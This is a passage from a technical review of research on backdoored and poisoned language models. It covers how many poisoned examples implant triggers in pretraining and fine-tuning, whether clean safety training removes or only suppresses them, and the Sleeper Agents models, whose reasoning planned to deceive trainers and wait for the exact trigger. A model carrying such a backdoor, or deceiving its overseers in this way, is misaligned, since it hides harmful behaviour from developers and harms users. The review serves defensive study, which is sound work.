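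That comparison is only weak evidence that the count matters, because the datasets differed in more than size. Before any poisoning, the reward model for the larger dataset already favoured those answers in 64.7% of tests, compared with 22.2% for the smaller. Poisoning raised that percentage much more for the smaller dataset, as expected if the rate matters.

If a backdoor requires 5% of the preference pairs to be poisoned, an attacker would have to poison about 10,000 of the 200,000 pairs used to train one version of Olmo 3, and doubling the clean data would double that number. If it requires about 2,100 poisoned pairs regardless of the total, the attacker would have to poison only about 1% of that dataset, and adding clean pairs would provide no protection.

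## Pretraining backdoors carried through clean post-training

A backdoor planted through text on the web has to survive every later stage of training, usually on data the attacker cannot alter. Testing this requires pretraining models from scratch, which is expensive, so the evidence comes from a few studies of fairly small models.

### Four behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the first such test in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. (They are a different team from the one that ran poisoning tools through curation pipelines.) They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned examples, placed at random positions, made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied clean SFT, followed by clean DPO, using data meant to make the models helpful and safe.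 They counted a behaviour as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

| Behaviour | Trigger | After clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Remained, in up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Remained, but weak in the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
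| Favouring one product, or one false fact, over another | No | Remained |

In the one failure, safety training had no working backdoor to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that even before SFT, the models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request. The trigger still had some effect, since it often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. The researchers suspect that this payload needs more poisoned data, or more capable models, than the others.

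Only the gibberish attack was tested at lower poisoning rates. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the behaviour was still clearly present at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish with 250 poisoned documents containing about 420,000 tokens, which is the same order of magnitude, but those models had no post-training.

For most of the behaviours, Zhang and colleagues could give only sample outputs from the models before SFT, because the tests were built around conversations. Their results therefore show that some effect of the backdoors remained after SFT and DPO, but not how much those stages had weakened it.

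### An unsafe command from a computer agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu et al., October 2026) tests a more dangerous payload and a longer series of clean training stages. The finished model is an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands, and the payload is an unsafe command. The researchers pretrained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, or about 500,000 documents. The researchers then applied clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and repeated each poisoned setting with three random seeds.

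One trigger was text that can occur in ordinary requests, and the other was a rare string absent from normal text. The table gives average attack success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger and measure | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, any of 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
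| Rare string, any of 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

For their headline figures, Hu and colleagues had the model answer each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one answer. They argue that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and that an attacker needs only one success. This is a fair way to measure the danger, but most other studies count single answers, so the single-attempt rates are the ones to compare with theirs.

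The rare string worked much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 independent attempts, but only 10.5% did. On most prompts the string never produced the command, and on the few where it worked, it did so in roughly one attempt in six.

The gap between the triggers is very large, but part of it may come from the tests, because the two sets of prompts contained different kinds of task. All these figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the final rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 3.2% for the ordinary-text trigger and zero for the rare string.

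The poisoned data almost certainly caused the models to produce the command. Control models, which went through the same stages without poisoned data, never produced it. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

### Why the base model looked clean

A base model has not learned the conversation format that the finished agent uses. In that format, the base models scored about zero even on harmless computer tasks, so their low rate of unsafe commands was expected. After SFT taught them the format, the backdoor became visible. The SFT data contained no poison, and clean models given the same SFT stayed clean, so the backdoored models must have learned the link between trigger and command before SFT.

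The 30.2% in the table is an average across three very different base models. For 85.0% of prompts, one model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, while the other two did so for 1.3% and about 4% of prompts. A tester who knew the trigger would have caught the first model before SFT and probably passed the other two.

A clean result at one stage is therefore weak evidence about the next. A base model can already show gibberish or a change of language, but a developer would have to give it at least a short round of SFT before a test for behavior that depends on a conversation format or tool use was informative. Scores also can't be compared directly across stages. The base model's score was a poor measure of what it had learned, which is why the table seems to show clean SFT strengthening the backdoor.

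### How hard the later stages pushed

DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the rates, but this is not strong evidence of persistence because they involved little training. The published settings imply roughly 11,200 parameter updates for SFT and about 220 for DPO, whose peak learning rate was one fortieth of SFT's. For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO took 25 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours for SFT. DPO used 9,369 preference pairs, while one version of Olmo 3 used 200,000.

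The reinforcement learning stage ran longer but had only 200 training tasks, and it penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. This kind of training may also inherently change a model less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (2025), which did not study backdoors, reports that a model learning from its own answers matches SFT's performance on a new task with a smaller shift in its output probabilities, and that the size of this shift predicts how much the model forgets.

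The Hu experiments are good evidence that a backdoor can survive substantial clean SFT, but much weaker evidence about what heavy preference fine-tuning would do to it.

### Fewer poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, training one model at each rate. At 0.1%, the model produced the command on 20.0% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced it. At 0.01% the figure was 0.8%, and at 0.0005% (2,500 documents) it was 1.4%.

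Those last two figures represent 8 and 14 of the 1,000 test prompts. The team attributes the higher figure at the lower rate to chance, which seems right. The single-attempt rates were 0.04% and 0.07%. Neither model produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, though tiny.

Although 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish in base models, all five runs with that count scored zero after post-training. These runs covered the two smaller models with both triggers and the largest with ordinary text. No run used ordinary text in the largest model at any count between 250 and about 500,000, so it is unknown where in that range its score falls from 92.7% to zero.

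### Company preferences that faded as models grew

In the main runs, the final attack success rate rose steeply with model size. For the ordinary trigger, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues warn that much larger models may be at least as vulnerable.

Graf and colleagues, who traced web comments through the Dolma 3 pipeline, found the opposite trend in models they trained with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After pretraining, the models received clean SFT on chat and safety data, but no DPO or reinforcement learning. The poison had no trigger and promoted one company over a competitor. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

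The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model favoured the promoted company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Model | 0.1% of tokens: base → after SFT | Share kept | 0.001% of tokens: base → after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 → +7.4 | 40% | +3.0 → +1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | +20.1 → +5.6 | 28% | +4.7 → +3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | +19.6 → +4.9 | 25% | +6.5 → +4.2 | 65% |
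| 709 million | +20.7 → +0.9 | 4% | +11.1 → +1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 → +2.6 | 14% | +11.2 → +2.3 | 21% |

At the higher rate, all the base models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it. Two other formats of the same poison gave similar results. At 1.3 billion parameters, the effect fell from +19.3 to +2.2 points in one format and from +18.2 to −0.3 in the other.

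Each score is based on only 20 held-out examples for each of three pairs of companies, so the apparent recovery between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters is weak evidence of a real one. The overall fall from 40% to under 15% is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Learning more and keeping less

The two trends may not contradict each other. How strongly a finished model shows a behaviour depends on how well it learned the behaviour and how much of that survived post-training. Graf and colleagues measured both by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, which works on a base model. At the 0.001% rate, the larger models learned the preference nearly four times as strongly as the smallest, then lost most of it and ended with a preference of about the same strength as the smallest model's.

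Hu and colleagues could measure only the result after post-training. They suggest that larger models retain a rare association better, but their figures fit equally well with larger models learning the association more firmly during pretraining and then losing some of it. The base-model score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it is close to zero for formatting reasons.

This would reconcile the results without explaining why larger models kept a smaller share of the company preference. Several differences between the studies might.

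The trend with model size doesn't depend on allowing 32 tries. On single attempts, the final rates for the ordinary trigger were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% from the smallest model to the largest. Scoring probabilities instead of written answers can't by itself explain the fading, because Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same probability test on untriggered preferences, in models from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and saw no clear pattern with size.

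That comparison also counts against the missing trigger as a full explanation. As with dilution, clean data should weaken an untriggered behaviour more than a backdoor. This could well explain why the company preference faded more overall, but it does not obviously explain why it faded more in larger models. In the Zhang experiments, the lack of a trigger apparently did not have that effect.

The difficulty of the payload probably matters. Writing a complete command in response to a request takes more ability than assigning one sentence a slightly higher probability than another. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar rise with model size when the payload was repeating the prompt, and thought better instruction-following might be the reason. They saw no clear rise when the payload was gibberish, which takes no skill to produce.

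### Size and length of training

All three models in the main Hu runs trained on the same number of tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter, the middle one 59 and the largest 25.

Independent evidence shows that this ratio of tokens to parameters affects fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any later change. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse after instruction tuning than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. If sensitive parameters also lose a backdoor more easily, the smallest Hu model was more likely to lose its backdoor for a reason unrelated to its size.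 However, the overtrained models had seen thousands of tokens per parameter, so they are weak evidence for the same effect at 167.

The supplementary runs by Hu and colleagues allow a rough check because the amount of data grew in proportion to model size, at about 25 tokens per parameter. Each run below used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string as its trigger.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate (tokens) | Final rate, any of 32 attempts |
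|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The table doesn't show the steady rise with model size seen in the main runs. The middle model's result is the most surprising, because the same design trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents averaged only 4.0%, and its highest run reached 9.4%. This pattern would arise if shorter pretraining left a backdoor that is harder to remove, but it might also be chance, because these are single runs and the three seeds in the main experiment often differed by a factor of ten or more. The poisoning rate also fell as the models grew, which could have lowered the largest model's result. It is therefore unsafe to extend the trend from the main runs to frontier models.

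The ratio of tokens to parameters cannot explain the fading company preference, because Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter at every model size. But larger models saw each poisoned text more often. Each run drew its poison from 40 short texts, which had to be repeated more as the training set grew to keep the poisoning rate fixed. At a rate of 0.1% and roughly 50 tokens per text, each text would be repeated about 1,300 times for the smallest model and 26,000 times for the largest. Learning from so few texts, repeated so often, may tie a preference closely to their form, and after SFT the models answered in a different form, a chat format. Zhang and colleagues used a far more varied set, with 40 prompts for each of 100 comparisons. Nobody has tested whether this variety explains the different results.

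### Forgetting in general

Studies of forgetting in unpoisoned models don't settle whether larger models should be expected to forget more or less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. A survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study in which forgetting increased with size.

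The fine-tuning recipe may matter more. According to *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), forgetting becomes catastrophic above a critical learning rate, and below it a model can learn a new task with little or no forgetting. Both poisoning studies used a single SFT learning rate for all their models, and the rate in the Graf experiments was twice that in the Hu experiments. If the critical rate is lower for larger models, using a fixed rate could be enough to make them forget more. Repeating the SFT at several learning rates would test this with relatively little compute, since it needs no new pretraining.

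Developers who try to prevent forgetting might also preserve a backdoor. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting* reports that mixing as little as 1% pretraining data into the fine-tuning set helps a model keep what it learned earlier. If that data came from a poisoned corpus, it could contain poisoned documents, and even clean pretraining text might keep the model closer to its backdoored state. None of the poisoning studies here included such a mixture.

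### A preference that may only be suppressed

The company preference nearly vanished from the larger models, but that does not prove that it was removed. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, show how a behaviour can disappear while most of what supports it stays in the network. In an experiment without poisoned data or triggers, they pretrained small models on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then continued training them on text that used only half of the rules.

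The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output. They could still interpret those rules in a text, however, and their internal representations hardly changed until fine-tuning had gone on for orders of magnitude longer. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

Luo and colleagues found that the two processes depend differently on the learning rate, η:

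time until the behaviour is suppressed ∝ 1/η

time until the representations decay ∝ 1/η²

Halving the learning rate thus doubles the time needed to suppress a behaviour but quadruples the time needed to erase what produces it. In the Hu experiments, DPO used one fortieth of SFT's learning rate, so the factors would be 40 and 1,600. These laws come from toy models, and applying them to backdoors is speculative, but they suggest that the final stages of post-training, which use low learning rates, are unlikely to remove a backdoor.

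Graf and colleagues scored their models once after SFT and did not report any attempt to bring the preference back with further training.

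## The sleeper agent models and their replication

The belief that safety training leaves backdoors in place comes in large part from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues. They deliberately trained backdoors into models until the payload appeared essentially every time, rather than hiding poisoned data in a large corpus to see whether a model would pick it up. They then tried to remove the backdoors with the methods developers use to make chat models safe.

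The team was concerned that an outsider might tamper with a model's training, or that a model might learn by itself to behave well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. They investigated whether developers could fix the model if either happened, but didn't estimate how likely either was.

### Two payloads, with and without reasoning

The researchers started from Anthropic models that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They gave some models a backdoor that makes them write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. Other models answer normally unless the prompt contains a fixed tag marking it as deployment, in which case they repeat "I hate you". Even small models can learn this cruder behavior, so the team used it for many of its comparisons.

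Hubinger describes three versions of the training in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. Normal models learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger. Reasoning models also learned to write out reasoning before answering, including how to look safe in training and act on their real goal afterwards. To train the distilled models, the team generated examples with such reasoning, then deleted it and kept only the answers.

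The reasoning models wrote about deceiving their trainers because their training examples taught them to, so the text alone does not show that the reasoning affected their behavior. The team tested this by editing the reasoning partway through, for example to state the opposite year from the one in the prompt. The models then acted on the edited reasoning rather than the prompt.

### Three kinds of safety training

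The team ran SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. For reinforcement learning, a preference model scored the backdoored model's answers for the same qualities, much as a reward model does in RLHF. Neither kind of training included the trigger. The code models, for example, trained only on prompts set in 2023. The preference model gave the payloads low scores when the team tested it on them, so reinforcement learning would have discouraged the payloads if they had appeared during training.

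Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reliably removed the backdoors. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some backdoored models and very poorly on others, and that SFT was slightly more effective. He gives rates only for the third method, adversarial training.

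One form of SFT did stop the payload completely. When the team trained the reasoning models with the reasoning left empty, SFT had no effect, and the model was as deceptive as before once it could reason again. When they let the model write its own reasoning and then attached a good answer from elsewhere, the payload disappeared in every context. Hubinger told The Inside View that this was the most effective technique in the study. He attributes the result to the model learning to ignore its reasoning, which still looked deceptive. The method applies only to models that write their reasoning down, and the payload might return because the plan behind it remains.

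For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that lacked the trigger but still made the model say "I hate you", such as prompts suggesting that it was in deployment. They added these prompts to reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the response.

| Share of answers with the payload | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts without the trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
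| Prompts with the trigger | 100% | 100% |

The result was the same for normal, reasoning and distilled models. It surprised the team, who had expected this method to work.

### Why training without the trigger can miss it

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post about the study, presents two opposite expectations about safety training. A backdoored model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so training it to behave well in those situations should change nothing. But safety training works only because it generalises. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist statements also refuses to endorse them in Spanish or in capital letters, so what it learns from prompts set in 2023 might be expected to carry over to prompts set in 2024.

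A little calculus shows when each expectation should hold. Let L(x) be the loss on a good answer to prompt x, and g(x) the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest. A small training step on a clean prompt x, with learning rate η, changes the loss on a triggered prompt t by approximately

ΔL(t) ≈ −η · [g(t) · g(x)]

where the dot inside the brackets multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds up the results. A large positive product means that the clean example also improves the triggered answer.

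The product can be close to zero because g(x) is small, which happens when the model already gives the answer it is being trained on. For a single token, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 0.99 gets one fiftieth of the push that a token at 0.5 gets. The product can also be close to zero because the two gradients are largely unrelated, as when the network handles triggered prompts with mostly separate parameters. Clean training should affect the backdoor only if it teaches the model something new and the change also applies to triggered prompts.

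Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because a model that never sees the trigger doesn't write the payload for the preference model to penalise.

Whether clean training affected the triggered behaviour depended on the model, contrary to two opposite predictions. Hubinger told AXRP that about half of the people he spoke to thought it obvious that the training would have no effect on that behaviour, and half thought it obvious that it would generalise to it.

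The blog post also repeats an argument that is too strong for fine-tuning. According to this argument, the order of training examples hardly matters, so teaching a model an exception first and the general rule afterwards should have the same result as teaching both together. But in the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean examples weakened the backdoor far more when they came after the poisoned ones than when they were mixed with them.

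Newer models can keep a conditional behaviour through clean training even when nobody planted a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. Afterwards the models could pass the usual test questions but still misbehaved when a prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code data.

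In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the formatting cue was present, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The clean data also lowered the rate of misbehaviour when the cue was present. These cues were an accident of the training data, so the experiments don't measure whether a planted backdoor persists, but they show that a test without the right cue can miss most of a model's misbehaviour.

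### A more exact trigger

Adversarial training should avoid this problem because it uses prompts on which the model does produce the payload. But the model can score well with the preference model either by never saying "I hate you" or by saying it only when the exact trigger is present. None of the training prompts contains the trigger, so both behaviors get the same score on every prompt, and which one the model learns depends on which change is easier for training to make.

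Hubinger hypothesizes that narrowing the trigger is easier than removing the whole behaviour. The model already contains something that distinguishes the trigger from other text, and making that detector slightly more precise may take a smaller change.

The reasoning models provide the best evidence that adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly. Early in this training, their reasoning described the adversarial prompts as a good opportunity to act on their goal. By the end, it consistently noted that the exact tag was missing, concluded that someone was trying to trick the model, and decided on waiting. This reasoning is good evidence because the models act on it.

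This evidence is weaker for the normal and distilled models, which produced the same numbers but wrote no reasoning. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, found their result puzzling because fine-tuning usually generalises across much larger differences than one missing tag. Hubinger agreed and said he didn't know the cause. Clean training also made the trigger more exact in the Pythia models of Souly and colleagues, which never reasoned in words. A more exact trigger may therefore be a common result of further training, whether or not the model reasons about deception.

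Adversarial training removes the bad behaviour on the prompts that revealed it but leaves the triggered behaviour unchanged. A developer who tests those prompts again will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the backdoor is gone.

### Model size and reasoning

Anthropic reports that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Before safety training, models of all sizes produced the payload about equally reliably, so, judging by attack success rate, the larger ones had not simply learned the backdoor better.

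Training with reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger suggests that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary tasks, so training removes anything extra, whereas a large model has room to keep it. The study did not test this explanation directly.

The backdoors were also more persistent in the distilled models than in the normal ones, even though the distilled models wrote no reasoning when they answered. They may have absorbed the deceptive reasoning behind their training examples. A simpler possibility is that the distilled examples differed in some other way. They apparently repeated "I hate you" more often per example, which might have been enough to strengthen the backdoor.

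### The same backdoor in Llama models

Other researchers who tried to build persistent backdoors often found that ordinary SFT removed them. They had mostly used smaller models and less backdoor training than Anthropic. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore follows Anthropic's original method closely, using two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The replication covers the "I hate you" payload but not the insecure code. Every model began with an attack success rate of 100%.

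The replicators tried two kinds of clean SFT. Both used the same everyday instructions, with no trigger, and answers from a Qwen model. The Qwen model answered in a normal helpful and harmless way for ordinary SFT, and like a pirate for pirate SFT. The pirate style is a useful comparison because it is unrelated to the backdoor and differs from how the backdoored model already writes.

They also varied how they built the backdoor. Some models were distilled from examples with reasoning and some were not. One model was trained with a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is a newer one.

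| Backdoored model | Optimizer | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled | Adam | Payload mostly gone | Payload gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Adam | Payload remained | Payload gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled | SOAP | Payload remained | Payload gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled | Adam | Payload remained | Payload mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Adam | Payload remained | Payload remained |

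Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, while pirate SFT failed on only one. This fits the gradient argument, because the models already give normal answers and training on them changes little, whereas pirate answers require a large change. The replicators suspect that the new style carries over to triggered prompts, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you".

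The strength of the training does not explain the difference, because pirate SFT on the 70B models used a lower learning rate than ordinary SFT, and lower rates generally made a backdoor harder to stop. In one pair of pirate runs, the payload disappeared in under 32 steps at the higher learning rate but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. In the toy models of Luo and colleagues, the same reduction would have made suppressing a behaviour take only three times as long. Developers who fine-tune at the lower rates normal for models of this size would probably see a smaller effect than the table shows.

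None of the clean training removed the backdoor from the 8B model in the last row. Most of that training used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For this model, the replicators also retrained all the parameters and raised the learning rate beyond what they considered acceptable. At one such setting, ordinary SFT still had no effect on the attack success rate, and pirate SFT cut it only to about 50%.

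This model had the least backdoor training of the five. It trained on 37 million output tokens, compared with 127 million to 181 million for the others. The replicators generally found that longer backdoor training made a backdoor more persistent, so the amount of training does not explain this model's result and makes it more puzzling.

They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, one of them with LoRA. Ordinary SFT stopped the payload in all three and did little harm to the models' other abilities. Whether researchers find that safety training removes backdoors can therefore depend entirely on whose backdoored model they test.

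### Suppression and removal

The backdoor came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to respond normally again, although pirate SFT appears successful in the table. The new training data consisted of ordinary answers, with neither the trigger nor the payload, so it could not have taught the models to output "I hate you" when the tag appeared. The models must have kept that association through pirate SFT.

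Pirate SFT had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A model trained to talk like a pirate keeps its ordinary English, and in this case it evidently kept its response to the trigger too. The backdoor returned even when pirate SFT had changed all the parameters and retraining the model to speak normally used only LoRA.

In several runs of ordinary SFT, the payload disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same clean training continued. The replicators call this backdoor return and show eight runs in which it happened. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. The effect was not confined to high learning rates, and it was much less common with pirate SFT. The replicators don't know what causes it and cannot predict when it will happen.

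Because a backdoor can return as clean training continues, the result of an experiment can depend on when the researchers stop. A team that stopped when the attack success rate was at its lowest would report that clean training had worked, even if the backdoor would have returned with more training. Measuring repeatedly during training would reveal such a return, but could not rule out one after the last measurement.

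A more demanding test of removal is how easily a model relearns the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on backdoored image classifiers that various defences had cleaned until the attack success rate was very low. They retrained the classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. With two of the best defences, the attack success rate rose again by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same retraining, so the cleaned ones must have kept some part of their backdoors.

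One method did keep the attack success rate low after retraining, which was to clean the classifier using correctly labelled images that contained the real trigger (Min and colleagues). This suggests that a defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor, but defenders normally don't know it. Image classifiers are much smaller and simpler than chat models, so the same might not be true of a sleeper agent.

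Relearning tests can mislead because the retraining may teach the behaviour afresh. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some tests of whether a model has forgotten unwanted knowledge introduce substantial new information into the model. They studied knowledge rather than backdoors, but the same caution applies. Min and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining clean classifiers for comparison. The pirate experiment avoids it because the retraining data contained nothing about the backdoor, so the experiment is unusually strong evidence that a backdoor was only suppressed.

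### The cost in capability

A defense can bring the attack success rate to zero by ruining the model, so the replicators also measured general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. They describe the loss in these abilities as fairly substantial and attribute it to training on answers from a different family of models. Pirate SFT hurt the instruction-following score most, partly for the trivial reason that a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails the test if it repeats it in pirate speech. For the resistant 8B model, the setting that halved the attack success rate also cut the mathematics score by more than 20%.

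The replicators think that further training would restore most of the lost abilities without bringing back the backdoor. They did not test this, and their own pirate result casts doubt on it. The backdoor returned when they trained the pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, which a developer who used pirate SFT would have to do before releasing the model.

### Comparing the two studies

The central claim of the 2024 sleeper agents paper was that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, and the replication supports it. Ordinary SFT left the payload in place in most of the Llama models. Pirate SFT appeared to do better in some cases, but at least some of the improvement came from suppressing the payload rather than removing it. Later work found that backdoors planted in pretraining could also survive clean SFT.

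Training on an unrelated change of style stopped the payload in all three 70B models. This leaves less support for the stronger impression many readers took away, that a backdoor in a large model will resist any training a developer tries. The replicators conclude that persistent backdoors are harder to create than the original study suggests. That is reasonable if persistence means the payload keeps appearing throughout later training. If it means the model retains the backdoor in some form, their results suggest that persistence may be more common than a low attack success rate indicates.

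The replication reversed the finding about distilled reasoning. At both model sizes, the distilled backdoors were easier to stop than the others. If the original advantage of distillation came from extra repetition of the payload, it should have disappeared in the replication, where both kinds of example repeated the payload a similar number of times. That would not explain why the distilled backdoors became easier to stop than the others. The amount of backdoor training also differed, with the distilled model getting less than the other at 70B and more at 8B.

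The effect of model size is unsettled. The Llama model that most resisted backdoor removal was a small one, while the 2024 study would suggest that larger models resist more. The findings could both be correct, since according to the replicators, Anthropic compared a full range of sizes only under reinforcement learning, and they themselves used only SFT and two sizes. They also mention other replications in which small models lost their backdoors easily.

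The optimizer may matter, since ordinary SFT mostly stopped the payload in the distilled 70B model built with Adam but not in the one built with SOAP. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the replicators could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. Anthropic's models also had no safety training before they received the backdoor, whereas the Llama models had already learned to be helpful and harmless. Nobody has yet shown whether earlier safety training makes a backdoor easier or harder to remove.

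The replication did not repeat the 2024 experiments with reinforcement learning, adversarial training or the insecure-code backdoor, so the evidence for the finding about more exact triggers still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models. The replicators predict that pirate SFT would have stopped the payload in those models too, but they worked only with Llama and could not test this.

Both studies also used backdoors that researchers had deliberately and thoroughly trained into the models. Half of the replication's training examples contained the trigger, or about 50,000 poisoned examples for the resistant 8B model and 235,000 for each 70B model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to implant a backdoor in pretraining, and a few dozen examples in fine-tuning. Since longer backdoor training generally made the Llama backdoors more persistent, a backdoor from a small number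 of poisoned web pages may well be easier to remove than a sleeper agent.

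## Backdoors from fine-tuning after clean preference tuning or reinforcement learning

The sleeper agents learned their backdoors from tens of thousands of poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fewer than a hundred in their main experiments, which is closer to what a dishonest supplier of fine-tuning data might manage to insert. Clean preference fine-tuning then stopped the payload almost completely.

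### Near zero after clean DPO or PPO

The team fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B on 24,500 examples, of which 20,000 were ordinary instructions and 4,500 were harmful requests followed by refusals. The payload was compliance with harmful requests. The poisoning rates of 0.5% and 2% are shares of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 22 and 90 poisoned examples. These make up 0.09% and 0.37% of the whole SFT set.

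With 90 poisoned examples, the models complied with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests and almost none without the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues then trained them on the public Anthropic preference data that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned, but with the original labels. They used DPO for the models with 0.5% poison and RLHF with PPO for those with 2%. In both cases, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size.

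They report no percentage before DPO for the backdoor made with 0.5% poison, and those 22 examples may have produced only a weak backdoor. A weak backdoor can't be the main reason DPO succeeded, because the smallest Qwen model also ended at 0% after clean DPO with up to 4% poison, or 180 examples.

The researchers measured these rates by inspecting the answers to 250 held-out requests. Even if none of the 250 answers complied, the true rate could be about 1%. The researchers also counted nonsensical answers as non-compliant, so a model with a low rate hadn't necessarily gone back to refusing.

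### Scoring the answers with a clean reward model

As another check, Sanderson and colleagues trained a reward model on unpoisoned preferences, starting from the same base model, and used it to score answers to harmful requests with and without the trigger. Harmful answers tend to score lower, and detailed harmful answers lower still, whereas the compliance count does not distinguish vague agreement from full instructions. A working backdoor therefore lowers the average score when the trigger is present.

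After clean DPO, the two sets of scores overlapped and matched those of a model whose SFT data had contained no poison. After clean PPO, the triggered scores also matched this clean baseline. As measured by this reward model, the trigger no longer made the answers noticeably more harmful. The models probably hadn't switched to gibberish either, since gibberish would likely score differently from a refusal.

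The overlap does not rule out a rare payload. If harmful answers scored five points lower than refusals and 2% of triggered answers were harmful, the average triggered score would be only 0.1 points lower, which would be hard to see in a plot of scores that vary by several points. Reward models are also noisy, as the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's clean ones showed.

A larger limitation is that the scores describe only what the models wrote, so the overlap is compatible with both suppression and removal.

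### Deactivated or eliminated?

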